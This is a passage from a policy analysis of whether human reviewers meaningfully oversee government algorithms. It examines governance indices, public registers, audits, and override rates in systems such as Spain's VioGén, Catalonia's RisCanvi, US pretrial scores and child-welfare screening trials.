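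Poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain all of the pattern within Africa, however. Frameworks on labour and skills there show evidence of implementation in 65.52 percent of cases, more than three times the rate for ethics and sustainability. The same researchers looked at the same governments, so if secrecy or missing websites explained the whole gap, skills programmes should have been hard to find too. Training courses do leave a more visible trace than ethical safeguards, because ministries advertise them to fill places. Some of the difference in implementation is probably real, but these figures don't show how much.

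### Comparing the two editions

The centre reports that between the two editions, the number of topics covered by the average country's frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. These figures probably show the direction of change correctly, because it is fairly simple to establish that a framework exists in 2025 and did not exist in 2023.

Scores and ranks are harder to compare between editions. The Global Center on AI Governance consulted regional experts and updated the measurement framework between the two, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). It also changed how it collected data and what the score combines. In the first edition, some countries scored above 75, and Adams and colleagues wrote recommendations specifically for them. In the second, Norway came first with 74.66. It is much more likely that the scale changed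 than that the best performers got worse during a period when the average country in the Global North added nearly three topics.

Even simple counts need checking. In the first edition, 24 countries had frameworks on gender, and the centre counts 29 new countries addressing gender since then. That makes 53, but the second edition has 55. Changing the list of countries or reclassifying some older documents could easily explain the difference, which is too small to matter much. However, a claim that a particular country rose or fell a few places between 2024 and 2026 would need topic-by-topic evidence for that country.

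The volume of data doesn't settle any of this, because each data point records something a researcher could find out about a country, and none of the published findings concerns how often an official departs from a recommendation. The annual report gives the total as more than 100,000 data points and the press release gives it as more than 68,000, perhaps because the smaller figure covers only the primary indicators.

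### What governments told the OECD

For its 2025 survey on the same question, the OECD asked governments about themselves, whereas the index relies on outside researchers. The survey data cover 2023 and 2024 and do not include Germany or the United States. The 36 countries that answered are mostly rich states, the group that does best in the index. All but one of them use AI, so low adoption does not excuse missing controls.

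All 36 have some form of guardrail, and 30 have a body that oversees or advises on AI in government. But these bodies mostly write guidance. In 27 countries they issue procedural guidance such as codes of conduct, while in only 4 do they carry out internal audits. The OECD found specific controls to be much less common:

| Control or practice | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before a system goes into use | 14 |
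| Audits after a system goes into use | 11 |
| Internal committees that review AI use | 12 |
| Studies of the impact of particular AI uses | 10 |
| Ways for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 |

In the country tables, seventeen countries reported having no audits, review committees or risk assessments. Sixteen of them were using AI, including Austria, Belgium, Finland, Italy, New Zealand and Sweden. Governments have good reason to mention any controls they have when answering an international survey, so their reporting none is better evidence of absence than an outside researcher's failure to find any.

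This evidence isn't conclusive, however. Denmark is also among the seventeen, yet it answered another question by reporting bodies that perform internal audits, produce reporting frameworks and enforce regulation. One question is about controls within the executive and the other is about what public bodies do, so a respondent could honestly answer them differently. Still, a reader who saw only the first table would get a poor impression of Denmark. An agency may also run its own checks without the central government knowing.

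According to the OECD's text, 10 countries study the effects of particular uses of AI, though its country table adds up to 9. The table also has columns for wider studies, of a whole sector, the whole government or the effects on society, and 20 countries have a "yes" in at least one of all these columns. More than 10 governments therefore measure the impact of AI in some way, but the total of 20 is not evidence of human oversight, because these studies deal with matters such as costs, efficiency and the quality of services. A study could show that caseworkers now close twice as many files without measuring how many of the refusals were mistaken.

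The count of 8 countries with feedback or complaint mechanisms comes from the survey's section on public engagement, and the OECD presents these mechanisms as an easy way to hear from people who use services. People in the other 28 countries may still be able to appeal, but the figure suggests that most of these governments have no routine way to use complaints to find out when a particular system keeps making the same mistake.

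Twenty-seven governments reported having ethical guidelines for the use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, and 21 reported offering training in using it responsibly. Only 7 reported having an accountability framework for misuse or errors. Ireland's interim guidelines, which stress human judgement, oversight and review, are the closest of the OECD's examples to a rule for the individual official.

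### Which kind of scarcity

The easier something would be to find, the more a failed search suggests that it doesn't exist. Laws and national policies are public almost by definition, so when a local expert spends weeks searching for a national framework on redress and finds none, there probably is none, or at least none that a citizen could use. The index is good evidence that AI-specific rules were scarce in 2023 and that they are spreading now, mostly in non-binding form. The OECD's answers are fairly good evidence that many governments that use AI lack central controls over it.

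The work of a reviewer is much less visible. An agency with excellent reviewers and an agency with none may both appear as blanks in an international dataset. Nobody can therefore conclude from these sources that competent human review is rare in practice, and a minister cannot cite a good score as proof that it takes place. The information that would let a parliament or a claimant tell such agencies apart is demonstrably scarce, which in Bovens's terms leaves a forum with little to question anyone about.

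The 18 percent figure on disclosure matters most because it affects how to interpret silence about human review. About 110 countries have no duty to disclose government systems, so we would expect silence there whether or not human review takes place. In the other two dozen, someone was obliged to describe the system, so a description that names no reviewer is stronger evidence that there isn't one.

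## Finding the reviewer: what public registers and audits show

Where a government publicly describes its systems, an outsider can look one up and try to find who reviews its recommendations. Suppose an adviser does this for the woman refused a housing benefit. The adviser can report "no human oversight" only with proof that nobody looks at refusals before they go out. If the entry doesn't mention a reviewer, one may still exist, so the adviser can say only that the agency has published no record of one. The entry may instead contain a line such as "a caseworker takes the final decision", with nothing about what the caseworker sees, how long she has or what happens if she disagrees. The adviser can then say that the agency has named a reviewer without describing the work.

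The agency's own register entry is the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, since the agency wrote it. A national inventory is self-reported too, but every agency answers the same questions, so gaps are easier to see. An information request can obtain internal documents. Auditors can go furthest, because they can ask for files, question managers and test the system themselves.

The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, has mapped 83 repositories of public-sector algorithms, although only about two dozen countries require disclosure. Presumably cities and single agencies run some of these repositories, and some governments publish voluntarily. But a repository can hold hundreds of entries without any useful information about human reviewers.

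### A caseworker with the final say

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues tested how much an outsider can learn by starting from a single register entry. They chose Avola, a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits. A contractor turned the written law into rules that the software applies, and legal experts checked the result. The city lists 18 systems in use and 2 retired ones, and classes Avola as high-risk.

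The Dutch city's entry for Avola is more detailed than many. US federal entries are typically a sentence long, as Schneier complains in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. The Dutch entry lists Avola's datasets, the legal articles it applies, and the ways to complain or request documents. It also records that staff have assessed the system's effects on data protection and fundamental rights. The city says that Avola makes no decisions automatically and that a caseworker has the final say.

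The researchers worked through this entry with eight people: four municipal staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. One of them, a legal adviser, objected that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. Caseworkers may be short of time, or they may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check, whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation. Such a requirement would make disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing with it.

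That "perhaps" matters because none of the eight was a caseworker, and the researchers did not report watching any casework. Their study shows only that the entry leaves open whether Avola's caseworkers give in to pressure. Requiring staff to justify departures might even be good practice, because it would leave a record of where they disagree with the software. Whether it discourages disagreement would depend on how long the form takes and how supervisors react to it, neither of which the public can see.

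The city also let the researchers read its fundamental rights assessment, which the public register only marks as done. They found no evidence of rights violations in it. But in response to a question about how the city measured Avola's errors, staff had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without an error count, the city cannot know how many errors its caseworkers catch. The assessment also mentioned legal tests before the tool went into use, but gave no details. One municipal employee linked such thin answers to a lack of expertise or resources.

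Complaints do not fill the gap, because the city passes each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, according to municipal staff. With no one tracking errors, ten similar complaints could reach ten caseworkers without anyone noticing the pattern. The thin assessment also has political consequences, because the city's aldermen rely on the results of these assessments when deciding whether to approve a system.

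So Avola has a reviewer whom the city has named but not described. De Troya and colleagues still think registers are worth having, and cite earlier research that found compiling one pushes an agency to take stock of its systems and their risks. A register may help the agency more than the public. Rotterdam's own auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

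### What the American inventory asks

The US inventory covers far more systems, but agencies do not have to identify a reviewer in it. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lists every field. Deployed high-impact uses have nine extra fields, which cover testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review of the AI use as a whole, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and public feedback. None records who reviews individual decisions, whether that person can overrule the system, or how many cases they handle.

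The inventory therefore contains no count of systems with human oversight. The nearest figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's file. Of 3,611 uses, agencies labelled 445 as high-impact, and reported the following about them:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
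| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

OMB asks whether the use has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", without mentioning a human. Software that shuts itself down would qualify, so the 37 systems in the middle row may not have human oversight, even though AI Analytics labels that row "human failsafe".

The blanks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because agencies have to answer only for deployed uses, and many of the 445 are still in development or on trial. The Brookings figure of more than 85 percent avoids this problem because it covers only deployed uses. Agencies answered the question on appeals for 128 uses, and one in eight of these had an established process. That is a low share for systems that by definition affect people's rights or safety, although agencies reported that a process was in progress for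 another 78 uses.

OMB's consolidated file can differ from agencies' own files. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed ones by April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The State Department's update that month gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Homeland Security missed the April deadline and posted its update months later (FedScoop, 2026). An adviser checking one system should therefore read the agency's latest file as well as OMB's.

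### Leaving the high-impact list

Agencies decide which of their AI uses are high-impact and so require answers to the nine questions. OMB presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but agencies can determine otherwise. They did so for 110 uses in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that it can be very hard to tell whether it is, because such systems usually inform a person who then decides.

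This makes it unusually convenient for an agency to claim that a human decides. The agency can argue that its software is not the principal basis for refusals because a caseworker signs them. It then has no duty to report whether the caseworker has been trained or whether anyone can appeal.

The evidence doesn't show how often agencies abuse this. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85 percent of the uses agencies flagged as risky in 2024 kept an equivalent label. Thirty-two lost it, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency gave "principal basis" as the reason. Eight uses gained the label. Some downgrades look harmless. For example, the Energy Department removed the label from Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant that would not normally determine anyone's rights. It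 is harder to explain why Health and Human Services labels only 2 of its 447 uses high-impact.

An agency can also keep the high-impact label and have its chief AI officer waive a safeguard, but it must then publish a summary of the waiver. These summaries are on separate agency websites, so a government-wide total is hard to find, and FedScoop found that most inventories mention no waivers. It describes a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory for which the Energy Department waived the independent review, even though it had labelled the tool not high-impact.

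Waivers may become more important at Homeland Security. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. An outsider could then find a safeguard in the policy that the department had waived for the system in question.

### Missing from the British and Dutch registers

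Unlike OMB, the British government asks departments to explain where a person enters the process. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, has separate headings for human review, staff training and appeals. But few departments had completed it by January 2025, about a year after the government made it mandatory for central departments. The public collection then held 33 records, according to a report that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee published that March. That count is now old, but most tools had no record at the time, so a missing record was weak evidence that a tool had no reviewer.

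For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations what AI they used or had used. They listed 433 systems, of which only 5 percent, or about 22, were in the national algorithm register.

Not every AI system has to be in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* page on the audit, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how often Dutch agencies broke a rule. The 433 systems also include 167 experiments and 141 systems that agencies had already stopped using. About two thirds of the systems mainly serve internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and don't need the kind of reviewer a benefit claimant would want. A Dutch system's absence from the register therefore shows only that there is no public record of it.

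### Asking for the documents

If the answer isn't in the register, the adviser can file an information request. The useful documents are the caseworkers' instructions, their daily targets, the form they use to depart from a recommendation, and the log of what they did. The adviser would learn more about the refused claim from a target of 150 files a day than from any description of the software. If the agency replies that it keeps no log of departures, that doesn't prove that nobody reviews the files, but it does mean the agency can't support a claim that its reviewers correct the software.

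In the Avola study, the civil society participants expected such requests to be a high barrier for ordinary citizens and to be used mostly by journalists, academics and ombudsmen. One member of the ombudsman's staff couldn't tell from the register which department handled the requests. Even a successful request may not help much, because someone who obtained Avola's rights assessment would learn that errors were too few to count, which would be useless in court.

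The documents may also no longer exist. According to the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether using an AI platform creates a federal record depends on the circumstances, such as whether the agency relies on the output in making a decision. A recommendation that a caseworker confirmed would therefore probably count as a record. But agencies may treat some AI-related records as "intermediary" and destroy them once the next record exists. If a federal agency classed its recommendations that way, a claimant who asked for the documents a year later might receive the refusal letter but not the recommendation behind it.

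### What auditors found

An auditor can reject an agency's own description of its AI use. The US Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026 and identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general then found an unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, although the model might flag borrowers' loans as fraudulent.

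A borrower who searched the inventory would have found nothing. The audit showed that the inventory was incomplete and that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Bracken doesn't say whether an official checks a flagged loan before the borrower is affected. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect information on every AI use across the organisation.

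Audits also differ in what they test. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked 20 agencies' early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory. Yet *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The dates may explain some of the disagreement, because GAO reviewed an inventory from before the April deadline for high-impact safeguards. In any case, finding the required information in an inventory does not show that the information is accurate.

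Dutch auditors have gone further and examined the algorithms themselves. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) covers algorithms chosen after a risk analysis, so its two-thirds failure rate should not be generalized to the rest of the Dutch government. A failure also does not necessarily concern human review. The court's test covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and ordinary IT controls, so an algorithm with an excellent reviewer could fail because too many people had access to it.

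The court's 2024 investigation is less detailed but more worrying for anyone relying on reviewers. For 35 percent of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether they performed as expected, sometimes because they had never set a goal. An agency that doesn't know whether its software works can't tell whether its staff are correcting it. The organisations also hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. The court saw an incentive to class systems as low-risk, much as American agencies have an incentive to avoid the high-impact label.

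### Proof that nobody is reviewing

There is positive evidence that some decisions are made without human review, though some of the best-known statements are easy to misread. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported no fully self-learning algorithms that carried out policy without human intervention. The 2022 audit noted that algorithms take millions of decisions automatically every month, many of them probably trivial. These statements can both be true, because software that follows hand-written rules isn't self-learning and can still issue decisions that nobody reads. A Dutch claimant can't tell from either statement whether her own decision was automatic.

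In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT work, not about benefit decisions. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and report back to staff, who would monitor them continuously and so be on the loop rather than in it. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop, so Rojas's view is not settled federal policy.

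## Measuring whether reviewers change decisions

Suppose the housing agency does log what its caseworkers do with each recommendation. The agency can then calculate the override rate (how often caseworkers depart from the software's recommendations) but not the catch rate (the share of the software's mistakes they correct), because the log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong. Published figures therefore tend to be override rates, and people often infer more from them than they support.

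### What a 3 percent override rate can mean

In a hypothetical example, an agency decides 10,000 claims, and its software makes the wrong recommendation in 800 of them. Caseworkers override 300 recommendations, correcting a mistake in 200 cases and replacing a sound recommendation with a wrong decision in the other 100.

| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker follows it | 600 | 9,100 | 9,700 |
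| Caseworker overrides it | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The override rate is 3 percent and the catch rate is 25 percent. Caseworkers let through 600 of the original 800 mistakes and added 100 of their own, so the agency still issues 700 wrong decisions, only 100 fewer than it would without review.

The effect of the 300 overrides depends on which recommendations caseworkers reversed. If they had overridden only sound recommendations, the catch rate would be zero and the agency would issue 1,100 wrong decisions. If they had overridden only wrong ones, the catch rate would be 37.5 percent and 500 errors would remain. The log would show a 3 percent override rate in both cases, so that rate doesn't prove that caseworkers are rubber-stamping.

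More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* the override rate and *c* the catch rate. Corrections make up *ce* of all cases and new errors make up *r* − *ce*, so the share of final decisions that are wrong is *e* + *r* − 2*ce*. In the example, that is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.04, or 7 percent. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The catch rate also can't exceed *r* divided by *e*, so if the error rate is known and the override rate is lower, reviewers must have missed some errors. In the example, the caseworkers missed at least 500. If the software had been wrong in only 200 claims, the same 300 overrides could have corrected every error.

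The formula assumes only two possible decisions, such as paying or refusing, so an official who rejects a wrong recommendation always makes the right decision. Officials who choose among several levels of risk can replace one wrong answer with another.

### Poland, and Spain's 95 percent

In 2014, Polish job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, as Niklas describes in *Profiling the unemployed*. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the system classed about a third of the unemployed as lacking "employment potential", which formally excluded them from most job programmes. Commentators often say that Polish clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred of these classifications. That figure is worth following up, but it isn't a finding without the counts behind it. A similar figure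 from Spain shows why the counts matter.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software recommends one of five risk levels, and the officer decides which to assign. The level determines how the police protect the woman and how soon they review her case, from 72 hours at the extreme level to 60 days at the low one.

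Spanish officials say that police accept VioGén's scores about 95 percent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study, which Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) identifies as the work of Zurita Bayona. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, also writes at one point that 95 percent of police *officers* left the score unchanged, which would be a different finding. If every officer overrode one score in twenty, 95 percent of scores would stand even though no officer always accepted them.

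*A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2021) provides a later and much larger count. It used Interior Ministry data on 44,655 cases that police opened between October 2016 and December 2017, and followed each case for two years, for a total of 252,689 follow-up assessments. Police kept the recommended level in 86.7 percent of these, raised it in 8.9 percent and lowered it in 4.4 percent. Police therefore overrode the recommendation in about 13 percent of assessments, more than two and a half times the rate the familiar figure implies.

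Their counts also show where the overrides fell:

| Level VioGén recommended | Assessments | Police lowered it | Police kept it | Police raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 117,379 | – | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Low | 88,000 | 5.0% | 88.4% | 6.6% |
| Medium | 39,314 | 11.7% | 82.8% | 5.5% |
| High | 5,971 | 22.9% | 75.3% | 1.8% |
| Extreme | 2,025 | 38.3% | 61.7% | – |

Officers who lower more than a third of "extreme" ratings are clearly not approving them automatically. But the counts don't show whether their reasons are good. High levels of protection use a lot of police time, so an officer might lower a rating because they know the danger has passed or because their station is short of staff.

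Both figures may be correct. The 13 percent covers only follow-ups, and officers may override a woman's first assessment less often. The software had also changed, and the version in the later data used weights derived from cases dating from 2015. One author works for the ministry that runs VioGén, and Eticas criticises such ties in research on the system. But counts leave less room for interpretation than claims about accuracy. Anyone who now cites a 5 percent override rate for VioGén should say which stage and version it describes.

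The Spanish data also seem to offer a catch rate. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues set an "optimal" level for each assessment in hindsight. It is the level the police had assigned if nobody reported new violence, threats or breaches of a protection order before the next review, and a higher level if somebody did. By this measure, VioGén's recommendation was too low in 15.5 percent of assessments and the police's level in only 7.6 percent, which makes it look as though officers halved the number of women with too little protection.

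The comparison's design favours the police. Suppose VioGén recommends "low", the officer chooses "medium" and nothing happens. "Medium" is then defined as the optimal level and the software's "low" counts as a mistake, although "low" might have been enough. Under this measure, an officer is never counted as wrong for giving too much protection. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the police's own choice. That is reasonable for building a better model, but it means that nobody can calculate a catch rate from their results.

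Deaths are also difficult to interpret. The Star reports that a judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the software had scored 55 of the women (56 percent) at negligible or low risk. In the follow-up data, about 81 percent of all recommendations were at those two levels. The lower share among the women killed suggests that the score carries some information about danger, although the comparison is rough because the periods differ. The 55 cases show errors that a reviewer needed to catch. They can't be used to estimate how many similar errors officers did catch, because a review of killings doesn't include women whom officers protected in time.

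### Catalan prisons

Catalan prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. About 750 professionals work with it, and a hundred of them are validators who decide whether the software's risk level fits the evidence. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said that the two match "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This is his estimate, and no published count supports it.

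The Catalan authorities commissioned an audit of the algorithm. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) found that the full version of RisCanvi gave a high-risk rating to only 28 percent of the inmates who later reoffended violently, and to 10 percent of those who didn't. The auditors examined only the software's output, not what staff did next, so the audit doesn't measure how many of these errors the validators caught.

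Together, the two give a rough ceiling on the share of the tool's errors that validators could correct. Dribia Data Research puts reoffending at around 5 percent. If that holds for violent reoffending, then among 1,000 inmates the tool would miss 36 of the 50 who reoffend and wrongly flag 94 of the other 950, making 130 errors. Validators who overrode the tool in 50 cases could correct fewer than two fifths of these errors, even if every override were right. The calculation is crude, since it treats a "medium" rating as a miss and no validator could foresee every crime. Still, if the official's estimate is close to correct, the validators can't be fixing most of the tool's mistakes.

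But staff and RisCanvi may agree often because both assess the same file competently. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts, well regarded by prison officials and rather more lenient than they are. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) reports instead that audits and outside assessments found a lack of trust among the professionals who use it. If staff distrust the tool and still agree with it in 95 percent of cases, the agreement is more worrying.

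Override rates also miss the judgment that people exercise before the software produces a result. Psychologists, social workers and others assess the 43 items in the full version of RisCanvi after interviewing the inmate, and VioGén likewise depends on an officer's answers. A psychologist who thinks an inmate has changed can record that in the items, and the software will then produce a lower risk level that she has no reason to override. The log will show agreement, although her judgment determined the result. Officials can also steer a score in this way towards a decision they have already made, and override rates would not reveal that either.

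### Judges who depart from the score

American judges, by contrast, often disregard the risk scores that many courts use when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine*, including what they describe as the first randomised field trial of such scores. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates people on nine factors, in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. But error rates, in both the lenient and the harsh direction, did not differ significantly from those in cases where the judge saw no score.

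An override rate of 30 percent is ten times the one in the invented example, and it came with no measurable improvement. But the trial compares judges who have a score with judges who don't, so it doesn't show whether the overrides were good or bad. Grimon and Mills (2026) also point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection workers, that the trial's first published analysis evaluated only one judge.

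Studies of overrides find that judges vary a great deal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Paying attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges helped them. Less successful judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave. An average override rate for such a court would combine judges who improve on the algorithm with judges who make things worse.

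Overrides can also be systematically unfair. A Kentucky reform set a default bail decision based on the risk score. Albright found that judges imposed harsher conditions than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in felony cases sentenced young defendants more leniently than the score suggested, and Black defendants more severely. The leniency towards young defendants could be deliberate, since a judge may think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance whatever the risk. A catch rate based on reoffending would misjudge such an override, because it reflects a view of what the defendant deserves rather than a prediction of crime.

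The influence of the Virginia scores weakened over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually deferring more to the software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance by judges. That seems fair for American criminal courts, where judges have high status and a strong tradition of independence, but we can't assume the same of a benefits caseworker with 150 files a day.

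### Child protection workers in Colorado

The best field evidence that officials and software can do better together comes from Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in a large Colorado county. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. They send one for roughly 30 percent of reports. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly selected the families for which the team would have an algorithm's score available at that meeting. The trial covered 4,681 children.

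The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of that history themselves. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams did not have to consult the score, but meeting notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

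Children whose cases the teams discussed with the tool later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, a difference of about 0.03 admissions per child from an average of 0.17. This narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six fell, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. The tool probably reduced harm, but how much is uncertain. The trial found no detectable change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though it was too small to provide much evidence on removals.

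Workers achieved this without doing what the score seemed to suggest. They investigated no more families than before, and with or without the tool, they were hardly more likely to investigate children with high scores than children with low ones. An inspector who checked whether the team "followed" the algorithm would have concluded that it made no difference. But teams with the tool chose different children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, although this result is again only weakly significant. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they did investigate, up from about 6 percent without the tool.

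The meeting notes offer a possible explanation. With a score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left workers more attention for the new allegation, which fits with the gains being concentrated in complicated cases. The tool may also have reduced racial bias. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with similar scores, and with it the gap nearly closed. That finding is based on only 170 Black children, so it needs to be replicated elsewhere.

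The trial of the Colorado tool is encouraging for human oversight because it shows that professionals can make better decisions when they use a score as one piece of information. It doesn't show whether a caseworker would notice that a recommended refusal was wrong. The tool gave a number and no recommended action, so workers had nothing to override and the researchers could not calculate a catch rate. Letting the algorithm decide alone for comparison would have been illegal and impractical, so they used a simulation, and estimated that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done by itself.

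Allegheny County's child welfare tool comes closer to that situation. It sometimes displayed an incorrect estimate of risk, which gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a natural test of whether hotline staff would notice. Lee and colleagues recount that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which Allegheny workers narrowed the gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. Together with the Colorado case, this is good evidence that human review of government software can work.

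### Would a different score have changed the decision?

An official who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same view without it. Measuring the recommendation's influence would require showing officials different scores for the same person, but it would be unethical to deliberately give someone a worse score than the evidence supports. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem at a selective American university by building two models of similar accuracy from slightly different historical data. The two models placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–2022 cycle.

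Applicants whose officers saw the more favourable of two models' scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed widely. This is reassuring for anyone worried that an applicant's admission might depend on a software developer's arbitrary choice. Officers also had essays, references and school records, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone.

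Officers who ignore every score aren't misled by bad ones, but they also get no help from good ones. The experiment compared two scores with each other, rather than a score with no score, so it can't show whether the tool was useful. And since admissions have no agreed right answer, nobody can say whether the officers' decisions were correct. Housing benefit claims are different because the law usually does supply an answer.

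Officials who resist a wrong score may still miss a biased system. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't. This may be partly because a reviewer can't see discrimination in one rejected applicant with a middling file, and would have to compare many files to notice that women with such files fared worse than men. The Allegheny result suggests that reviewers can still reduce bias, but those workers drew on experience of real families and didn't need to spot the bias to reduce it.

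Results from crowdsourced workers may not hold for professionals. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, with the help of a machine-learning version of the risk assessment tool RisCanvi. The 2022 version of the paper reports that specifically recruited participants made more accurate predictions than crowdsourced workers doing identical tasks. The professionals interviewed for the study rejected full automation but saw uses for the software in training, in making assessments more consistent and in double-checking hard cases.

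### Why the results differ

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled more than a hundred studies, was for some years the standard summary of this research. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. According to Wilson and colleagues, the losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI outperformed people, but the combination tended to do better than either alone where it didn't.

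Vaccaro's benchmark is demanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caseworkers alone decide 70 percent of claims correctly, the software alone 90 percent, and the two together 85 percent. The combination fails this benchmark because the agency would do better with the software alone, but it is a large improvement over the old system of caseworkers alone. Colorado's main result and the trial with judges use the second comparison, and the admissions experiment uses neither. Much of the apparent conflict between findings that human review fails and findings that it works comes from people answering different questions.

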